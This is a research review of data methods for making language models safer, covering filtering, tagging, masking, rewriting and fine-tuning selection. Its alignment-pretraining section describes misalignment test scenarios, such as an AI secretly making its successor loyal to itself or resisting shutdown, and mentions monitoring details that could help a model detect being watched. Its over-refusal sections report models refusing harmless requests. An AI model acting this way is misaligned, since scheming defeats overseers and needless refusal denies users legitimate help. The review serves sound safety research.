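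The same trend suggests that for the 240 trillion tokens in one version of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would beat using one common set of filters at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite, so quality filters should stay useful for some time.

Their study didn't test harm filters, measure safety or include post-training, but it weakens the performance case for discarding rough, low-scoring talk, at least for developers with enormous computing budgets. It doesn't weaken the case for deleting instructions for weapons, because a model that can learn something useful from almost any text can presumably learn dangerous facts too. That would fit Maiwald and colleagues' finding that filtering made a bigger difference in larger models.

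### Deleting bad examples or adding good ones

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly compared deleting text with adding it. They studied a different disposition, misalignment, which covers behaviour such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. They tested whether stories about AI systems that behave this way teach a model to do the same when told that it is an AI assistant. Each of their 4,174 test questions gives a scenario and two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to it.

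The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For the deletion model, they used a list of terms to find text about AI in general and about hostile fictional machines, then replaced it with other text from the same collection. This affected 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They trained two other models on all the original text plus generated documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news stories, research papers and fiction, and showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in situations like those in the test. The researchers generated no documents for 1,503 of the test questions, to see whether any effect would extend to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

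| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories helped much more than deleting text, though deletion also helped. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because the filter removed whatever the web happened to say about AI, while the added stories included about 2,800 documents for each matched question. Testing on held-out questions partly addresses this objection, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions from writing on AI safety. Random choice between the two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect a weak preference more than a settled bad disposition. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because of the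 cost.

The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on stories of badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues' account would predict this result, which came from a model nearly seven times as large as theirs. But timing matters, because some versions that received the bad stories only late in training stayed more misaligned.

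Tice and colleagues prefer adding stories to deleting harmful text for several reasons. A developer doesn't have to find every harmful passage in a huge collection, and doing both worked about as well as adding stories alone. Many of the added stories also show an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it, which deletion can't supply. The deletion model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so its training data had few examples of anyone weighing such a choice.

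They still see a use for deleting some text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being watched. This exception fits the distinction between knowledge and disposition, because here the developer wants to keep facts from the model.

Adding the good stories modestly lowered average scores on seven ability tests, by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for deletion. None of those tests measures how well a model converses. The stories don't have to be added early. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. But the stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

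Adding text hasn't worked so far against dangerous knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false facts, then mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining, hoping the models would learn wrong answers instead of right ones. The false papers gave no clear improvement over deletion alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

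## Is it better to delete harmful text, label it, mask it or rewrite it?

Each of the main experiments compares only some of these methods, so there is no overall ranking. For abusive language, labelling and masking have given a better balance of safety and ability than deletion. For dangerous knowledge, replacing individual tokens with a blank marker has worked better than deleting whole documents. In the largest test of rewriting, rewritten text alone made the model somewhat safer, and adding refusals and moral lessons helped more.

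### Labelling

An early test of conditional training came from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For toxic text, they worked as follows:

1. A program splits each document into sentences.
2. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, scores every sentence.
3. The program puts a good tag in front of each sentence that passes a threshold and a bad tag in front of the others.
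4. The model trains on the tagged text with the ordinary loss, so it learns to predict the tags as well as the sentences.
5. When the model is in use, the developer starts its text with the good tag.

Tagging whole documents could put everything Ben said to Ana under the bad tag. If each sentence were tagged separately, only "Shit, I'm sorry" would get the bad tag, and the model would learn his objection and his question as good text. Korbak and colleagues also found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging documents.

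Their models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They compared conditional training with ordinary training and with four other methods. Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest, so that every model saw the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training kept the bad sentences but reversed the lesson. If the model gives a token in a bad sentence the probability $p$, its penalty is

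$$-\log(1-p)$$

A probability of 0.9 now costs 2.3, and a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01, so the model learns to avoid the token.

The other two methods change how much each sentence counts. In reward-weighted regression, a sentence with the score $R$ gets the weight

$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that probability rises. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic one has a weight of about 0.14. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts a predicted score from $R$, so a sentence gets more weight when it scores better than predicted.

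Conditional training lowered toxicity the most. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. The model also matched or slightly beat the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, although its writing used a less varied vocabulary. The two weighting methods lowered toxicity only a little and reduced the model's abilities more.

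Korbak and colleagues also tried to prevent models from revealing personal information and from writing badly formatted Python code. Filtering ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted output on every task, but on these two extra tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training was the best defence against prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, but the model trained this way was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. No method was fully secure. When a language model kept improving its hostile prompts over ten rounds, every model's output kept getting worse.

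Later work supports labelling at a larger scale, although it doesn't repeat this comparison. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 team got good results on toxicity with tags on only part of the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* describes tagging for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 14 times as many as Korbak and colleagues' model. A program inserts a single warning tag at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of token positions, and leaves safe text untagged.

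The model learns to predict the warning tag near harmful text, and a search method called SafeBeam uses these predictions during generation. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next, discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *Safety Pretraining* therefore fine-tuned its models on school maths problems before measuring attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Attack success was about 8% when the tags had been in the pretraining data and about 30% when they had been added only during instruction fine-tuning. This supports tagging early, but it is weaker evidence for tagging over deletion, because the model with early tags had also learned from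 rewritten text and refusals.

### Masking

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that labelling still trains a model to produce harmful text, and that anyone who has the weights can work out how the tags operate and use them to request it. Their alternative, SLUNG ("selective loss to understand but not generate"), keeps harmful tokens in the model's input but never rewards the model for predicting them.

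SLUNG first uses a classifier to flag harmful sentences. One version masks their tokens, and the other applies the unlikelihood penalty. Both train normally on everything else, including the text after a harmful sentence. If somebody replies to an insult with "What did I do to you?", the model has to make some sense of the insult to predict the reply.

Wang and colleagues took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, and repeated its last 4 billion tokens of pretraining. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the model's original toxicity filter. They compared the result with a model trained normally on the same Reddit documents, a model trained only on the harmless sentences in those documents, and the original OLMo 1B, whose makers had deleted most toxic text from its training data.

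The researchers then measured how toxic each model's writing was, and how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but had the worst recognition. Training on harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the model needed examples of real toxicity. Normal training on the toxic documents improved recognition but made the model's writing much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG had better recognition than the normally trained model, and their writing was far less toxic. They still had the best balance of recognition and low toxicity after fine-tuning on 150,000 instruction examples.

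In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked every author's name. When they asked about these authors, the masked model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal fine-tuning. Instead, it wrote "she" or left the subject out. Its answers were fully correct 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% after normal fine-tuning, so it had learned many facts about people it rarely named.

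Teaching a model to avoid masked words is useful when the words are slurs, but if the mask often covers harmless words, the model could learn to avoid those too. This could happen with "you", since Yue and Vance found that language models over-flag comments containing it. A model that avoided addressing people directly would have more trouble asking them what they meant. The effect would probably be weaker than with the names, because a faulty detector would still leave many uses of "you" unmasked.

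Rathi and Radford compared masking with deletion for removing knowledge instead of toxicity. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. When they replaced medical tokens with the blank marker, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Deleting whole documents instead raised that fraction to about 1/30. In a separate test at 521 million parameters, filtering tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

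The 7,000-fold figure is for the blank marker, not plain masking, and the difference matters for models whose weights are public. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the lost ability. Their baseline was a method that removes knowledge after pretraining. An attacker needed 1.5 times as much text as the baseline if the developer had deleted documents, 3 times as much after plain masking, and 13 times as much with the blank marker.

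Deleting whole documents also made the model worse at deciding what to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. But the model trained without medical documents over-refused severely, rejecting ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

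They suspect that blanking makes the task easier because the model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Blanking may not work for abuse, since most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences. Recognising abuse depends more on how people use words than on which words they use, and Longpre and colleagues' results on toxic text suggest that a model has to see some abuse to learn this.

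Token filtering needs a label for every token, which would be expensive to get from people. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it can cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. Training it takes a small fraction of the computation needed for pretraining.

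This classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but was a worse filter, because a correct decision about a whole document can still delete its harmless sentences or keep a few medical ones.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, although further errors made less difference. They found that flagging far more text than seems necessary and training a larger model partly makes up for these errors. The larger model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, but such aggressive filtering lowers performance on everything to some extent. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did nearly as well as those trained on token labels, so a developer may not need to label individual tokens.

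Flagging more text works less well when a toxicity detector already flags certain kinds of harmless talk too often, because it removes even more of that talk.

### Rewriting

*Safety Pretraining* tests rewriting on a large scale, starting with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. Two detectors scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used the higher score to miss as little harm as possible, which also creates more false positives. A false positive does less damage with rewriting than with deletion because rewriting keeps the facts, although it loses the original way of talking.

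They kept texts that scored 0 and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. The model followed 12 prompts for different formats, such as podcasts and classroom lessons, and added explanations of why the subject was harmful. The rewritten collection has more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the model turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history of racism.

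That rewrite added conversation to a page that had almost none, so rewriting can increase the amount of dialogue in training data. But the dialogue is a model's imitation of a parent explaining something, in which the child asks short, convenient questions and the parent answers in full. Using the same method on real arguments could replace their hesitations, objections and misunderstandings with tidy lessons.

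The researchers used a language model to turn each of the worst texts, those with scores of 4 or 5, into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and, where appropriate, offers an alternative. For variety, they then often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as "student" and "teacher". This also presents an assistant's refusals as the way ordinary people talk. They also rewrote the same refusals as articles, a third kind of text that they call moral education.

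They added these measures one at a time and, after fine-tuning each model on harmless data, measured how often attacks succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on the raw text. Training only on texts that scored 0 raised it to 43.8%, probably because the model had never learned what harmful requests look like. Adding the rewritten texts lowered it to 33.6%, adding refusals to 25.1%, and adding moral education to 20.0%. Adding tags and SafeBeam as well lowered it to 8.4%.

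The researchers' figures don't support their claim that moral education brought the largest gain. It lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals, 10.2 for rewritten text, and 11.6 for tags and SafeBeam together. The order of the steps may also matter, since the researchers didn't test moral education without the other ingredients.

The rewritten texts lowered attack success by only 5.2 points compared with raw text, so most of the improvement came from showing the model how to refuse and from steering it as it generated text. Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding stories of well-behaved AI helped more than deleting text about AI.

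Rewriting on this scale takes a lot of computation. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, not counting the computation for scoring the texts or reading the originals. If the model being trained were much larger, the same rewriting would be a much smaller share of the total computation.

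Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to change only the toxic parts of a text. They prompt a language model to rewrite the text without the toxicity, and compare its predictions at each token with those of a second, small model that they fine-tuned on hate speech. If the hate-speech model predicts a token much more strongly than the main model does, they make the main model less likely to choose it. They suppress more tokens, and suppress them more strongly, when the two models' predictions are further apart.

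They produce several versions of each text at different levels of randomness and keep the one with the highest score:

$$\text{Score} = \lambda(1-t) + (1-\lambda)s$$

Here $t$ is the version's toxicity according to Detoxify, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ sets which of the two matters more. Both $t$ and $s$ usually lie between 0 and 1.

This rule can select a version that has lost the cooperative part of a conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rewrite of Ben's reply keeps his question and has a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.90. Another replaces the question with general sympathy and has a toxicity of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.85. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the first scores higher, 0.94 to 0.92. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the second scores higher, 0.976 to 0.972. The formula has no separate term for whether the rewrite keeps the question. The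 main model also rewrites the whole text, so it can change the harmless parts too.

Shao and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning existing models on the rewritten text rather than pretraining new ones. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced this share from 42% to 18%. They report similar improvements for three models with about 7 billion parameters. They used Detoxify both to select the rewrites and to score the final models, so some of the improvement could come from toxic wording that Detoxify doesn't detect. The training texts were hateful statements about social groups, unlike most human conversation.

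Rewriting sometimes leads to deletion because the model refuses to rewrite a text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a project that used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase toxic texts because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o. It still refused some of them, and the researchers dropped those texts. If the refusals cluster around particular subjects, a rewritten collection will have gaps on those subjects, just as a filtered one would.

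### When to start

A developer can use these methods throughout pretraining or only in part of it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared different starting points, using the data and model size from *Safety Pretraining*. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens. They saw only safe text until they switched to a mixture that included rewritten texts, refusals and, in some versions, warning tags. The switch came at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The model that never switched is an example of deletion alone.

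The best starting point depended on how the model generated its replies. After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 20% gave the lowest attack success rate with ordinary text generation, while starting immediately gave the lowest rate with SafeBeam. Before any fine-tuning, with ordinary generation, starting at 20% or 60% was safest and plain deletion was least safe.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more firmly once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. But SafeBeam relies on a close link between the tag and harmful text, which has longer to form when tagging starts early. In support of this, they found that earlier tags made it easier to separate safe from harmful text in the model's internal state.

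Starting earlier also means training on more rewritten text and more refusals, so timing is not the only difference between these models. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text did not always make a model safer. That is a good answer for ordinary generation, where starting at 20% beat starting immediately, but not for SafeBeam, where the model trained on the most such text was also the safest.

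An early start didn't reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% for an immediate start, 36.7% for a start at 20%, 35.6% for a start at 60% and 36.1% for plain deletion. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the immediate start scored 12.7% and plain deletion 6.0%, perhaps because the rewritten texts contained facts that deletion removed. Models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary generation, but refused slightly more of them with SafeBeam.

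Korbak and colleagues found a clearer advantage for starting immediately. In their test on personal information, tagging throughout training scored 0.0013 for unwanted output, compared with 0.0018 for tagging only in the second half. Their models that started late had already trained on unfiltered text and had to unlearn some of it, while Sam and colleagues' models that started late had trained only on safe text. A delay therefore seems less risky when the early data is clean.

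### Costs and effects on conversation

The table puts the best measured results side by side. They come from different tests, so a larger improvement in one row doesn't mean that method is better than another.

| Method | What the model can still learn from | Best measured result | Model size | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of all but the safest text (*Safety Pretraining*) | Only texts that scored 0 | Attack success rose from 38.8% to 43.8% | 1.7 billion | Lost facts and poorer handling of harmful requests |
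| Good and bad tags (Korbak and colleagues) | All the text | Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | 124 million | Scoring every sentence; less varied writing |
| Masked or penalised sentences (Wang and colleagues) | Harmless text, with harmful text as context | Better recognition of toxicity than normal training, with far less toxic writing | About 1 billion | Scoring every sentence |
| Blanked tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Harmless text, with gaps | 7,000-fold loss of training efficiency on medical text, compared with 30-fold for deletion | 1.8 billion | A small token classifier; slight loss in biology |
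| Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons (*Safety Pretraining*) | Facts in new wording, plus added examples | Attack success fell from 38.8% to 20.0% | 1.7 billion | Scoring the collection and generating over 100 billion tokens |
| The same with warning tags and SafeBeam (*Safety Pretraining*) | As above, plus tagged harmful text | Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% | 1.7 billion | As above, plus slower replies |
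| Rewriting aimed at toxic parts (Shao and colleagues) | Most of the original meaning | Prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 42% to 18% | 1.5 billion | Two models running at once and several versions of each text |

None of these studies counted clarifying questions, acknowledgements, disagreements or repairs. Several measured over-refusal or the quality of replies to ordinary instructions, which affect users but mostly concern single replies. For example, *Safety Pretraining* reports no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although its introduction mentions a modest drawback.

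Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring conversation by testing how well their models predict harmless Reddit text. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original OLMo, without the extra Reddit training, scored 18.78. Training on harmless Reddit sentences alone gave 17.19, and masking gave 17.14, so keeping the toxic sentences as context did not worsen the score. The unlikelihood penalty gave 17.91.

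All the models scored about the same on general web text and other ordinary sources, so the penalty did damage only on the kind of text that the toxic sentences came from. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from the style of all Reddit comments, including harmless ones. They had limited the penalty to sentences that the classifier was almost certain were toxic, because applying it to doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

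Masking is therefore safer when a detector makes many mistakes about informal talk. If the detector wrongly flags a sentence, the model learns nothing from it under masking, but learns to avoid harmless words under the penalty. Masking would still lose Ben's only acknowledgement, "Shit, I'm sorry", because the classifier judges whole sentences and this one contains swearing. His objection and his question would remain. Wang and colleagues report perplexity only for the base models, so it is unclear whether the difference between masking and the penalty lasts after a model is trained to be an assistant.

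## How are fine-tuning conversations chosen and weighted?

A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining collection, so a few hundred conversations can change how an assistant behaves. Developers usually combine several kinds of example. Demonstrations show good replies to ordinary requests, and developers can cheaply generate more of them with a model, as synthetic dialogues. Refusals show the assistant declining harmful requests. In borderline cases, the request sounds harmful but isn't, and the assistant answers it helpfully. To set the proportions, researchers can train a model on each of several mixtures and compare the results.

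### Adding safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a small number of refusals to the fine-tuning data made models much safer. They started with 20,000 ordinary instructions and replies from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. For the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke an earlier chatbot, such as "How do I break into a house?" They used GPT-3.5 to turn these into instructions and write safe replies, mostly refusals, which they checked by hand. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on the Alpaca data plus between 100 and 2,000 of these examples.

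Without any safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples lowered its harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the mixture) lowered them substantially. Its scores on general tests did not fall. But with 2,000 examples, about 9% of the mixture, it was overly cautious in its replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

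Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound harmful. If almost every training request containing "shoot" or "kill" gets a refusal, a model can lower its loss by refusing whenever those words appear. Adding borderline requests with helpful answers raises the loss of a model that does this.

Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety examples phrased as instructions. A set of safety examples therefore needs variety in form as well as the right size. In contrast to sets of 2,000 examples, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes repairing a fine-tuned model with a single, carefully selected safety example.

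### Testing for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with pairs of similar prompts. One prompt asks about killing a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its partner asks about killing a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both or answer both, so it fails on one of them. The test has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions and questions about video games. Its 200 unsafe prompts differ from the safe ones as little as possible.

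Results in 2023 varied widely. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused a question about where to buy a can of coke, because "coke" can also mean cocaine. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. One version of Mistral 7B refused almost no safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

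Leading models now over-refuse much less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated on six current models, so they no longer show differences between such models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But progress is uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

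Over-refusal remains common among some models that anyone can download. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models, most of which are a generation or more behind the leading models. The table gives results on OR-Bench, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful reply |
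|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so safe models don't necessarily refuse more harmless requests. But the models came from different developers, who used different training data and methods. Bianchi and colleagues found that within a single method, more refusals in the training data can still cause more over-refusal.

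Some of the failures affect ordinary conversation. In one test, a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. The user asked for nothing, and a friendly acknowledgement would have been enough, but Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas also found many refusals of harmless prompts about persuasion and political disagreement.

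Most over-refusal tests use single prompts, although context often shows that a request is harmless. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) therefore adds multi-turn scenarios to a set of 580 single prompts. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that accept audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests. All the models refused less often on average when they also received a written description of the background. An assistant could sometimes get the same information by asking the user a clarifying question.

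Developers have several ways to reduce over-refusal besides adding borderline cases:

- *Refusal Tokens* (2024) applies conditional training to refusals by adding a tag for each category of refusal to the training replies. This lowered refusals of safe XSTest prompts by over 5%, and the developer can adjust the refusal rate afterwards by suppressing the tags.
- *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a score for helpfulness and a score from a language model that checks for refusals.
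- OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can move, becoming more cautious for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

### Learning a weight for each conversation

Choosing a proportion for each kind of example still treats all the examples of one kind alike. Bilevel selection instead learns an example weight for every conversation. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, introduced a version for keeping models safe during fine-tuning. It needs a trusted set of safe conversations and a set of candidates that may include harmful ones, and it has two nested objectives:

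$$\text{Outer:}\quad \min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);\,s_j\big)$$

$$\text{Inner:}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;\,x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the average loss per token of a reply, the $s_j$ are the $M$ trusted conversations, and the $x_i$ are the $N$ candidates. Each candidate has an adjustable score $\omega_i$, which determines its weight:

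$$w_i = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_k e^{\omega_k}}$$

The inner objective trains the model on the weighted candidates. The outer objective measures how well that model predicts the trusted replies, and SEAL changes the weights to improve the result. Exact optimisation would require retraining the model after every change to the weights, so SEAL alternates between small updates to the model and small updates to the weights.

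SEAL trains two copies of the model to decide which weights to lower. The main copy learns from the trusted set and the weighted candidates, while the comparison copy learns only from the weighted candidates. The gap $g_i$ is the main copy's loss on candidate $i$ minus the comparison copy's loss. A large gap means learning from the trusted set made the candidate harder to predict, which suggests the candidate conflicts with that set.

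Suppose three candidate conversations have equal weights. In the first, the assistant directly answers a cooking question. In the second, it gives a burglar step-by-step advice. In the third, a user asks how to get into a house without a key, and the assistant replies, "Is it your own house, and what kind of lock does it have?" The losses below are invented.

| Candidate reply | Main loss | Comparison loss | Gap | Weight before | Weight after |
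|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 33% | 58% |
| Burglary advice | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 33% | 16% |
| Clarifying question | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 33% | 26% |

SEAL picks one candidate at random for each update. Processing all three together gives the rule

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i - \alpha\, w_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\bar g$ is the weighted average gap, here 0.6. With all scores starting at 0 and a deliberately large step size of 3, the cooking answer's score becomes $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-0.1 - 0.6) = 0.7$. The burglary advice gets −0.6 and the clarifying question −0.1. Converting these scores to weights gives the last column. The main copy then trains on the reweighted candidates, and the process repeats.

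The clarifying question loses weight although it is harmless. This could happen if the trusted set contained only full answers and refusals, since learning from those would make questions less likely as replies. If the trusted set included good clarifying questions, the gap could be negative and the weight would rise. The choice of trusted conversations therefore also determines which kinds of harmless reply count as acceptable.

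Shen and colleagues dropped the comparison copy in their experiments to save memory, and assumed that its loss would be close to zero. The gap then equals the main copy's loss, so anything that makes a candidate hard to predict can lower its weight. Slang or an unexpected objection could lower the weight of even a safe reply.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In their main test, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 112,000 examples, about a fifth of them potentially unsafe. Each selection method kept 80% of the examples. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' replies to harmful instructions with those of a model trained on all the examples. SEAL's replies won 69.3% of the comparisons, compared with 56.3% for random selection and 54.0% for DSIR, which selects examples whose words and short phrases resemble those in the trusted set. The win rate was 64.5% for keeping all the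 data and adding a few safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues had done, and 77.3% for combining SEAL with added safety examples.

On another model, Merlinite-7B, adding safety examples scored slightly higher than SEAL on the same test (62.9% compared with 61.5%). Random selection also did surprisingly well when Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the data. It improved average safety by 15.2 points over training on everything, compared with 14.2 and 14.5 for two versions of SEAL, probably because the model had seen far fewer harmful examples and trained for less time. SEAL preserved slightly more ability on ordinary tasks, but its selection took 14 to 20 hours of computing, while random selection took none. When they kept 80% of the data, SEAL did clearly better, improving safety by 15.7 and 19.1 points compared with 5.0 for random selection.

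Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, identified a weakness in SEAL. When they applied it to Shen and colleagues' data, the top 5% of candidates received 42% of the total weight. Most of the others had weights so close to zero that their ranking meant little, although the ranking decides which ones to keep. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for uneven weights to the outer objective:

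$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a candidate's share of the total weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is lowest when all the shares are equal. With this penalty, the top 5% received 13% of the weight.

They tested their method, S-BDS, on 25,000 medical conversations from a website where patients put questions to doctors. A language model had rewritten 20,000 of the replies to make them safer, and the other 5,000 were original replies with high risk scores. All the selection methods kept 80% of the candidates. One of them, LESS, selects examples that would change the model in a similar way to the trusted examples. For a patient-safety test, the table gives the share of replies that a language model judged safe.

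| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random selection | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| DSIR | 62.7% | 81.3% |
| LESS | 63.1% | 82.0% |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 82.6% |
| S-BDS | 69.3% | 85.6% |

S-BDS came first on both models, but its lead calls for caution because random selection also improved safety on Llama. A random 80% of the data has about the same proportion of harmful replies as the full set, yet training on it raised Llama's safety by 5.6 points. That gain must have come from something other than better data, such as shorter training, or chance, since the researchers used only one random seed. S-BDS beat random selection by 6.4 points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen, so its advantage is not much larger than a gain that didn't come from choosing better data.

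*Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for bilevel selection, measured by loss. Llama 3 8B had a loss of 0.85 on new safe conversations after bilevel selection, compared with 0.92 after random selection and 0.88 after training on an equal mixture of trusted and candidate data. This is weaker evidence about harm, because the outer objective is to minimize loss on trusted data.

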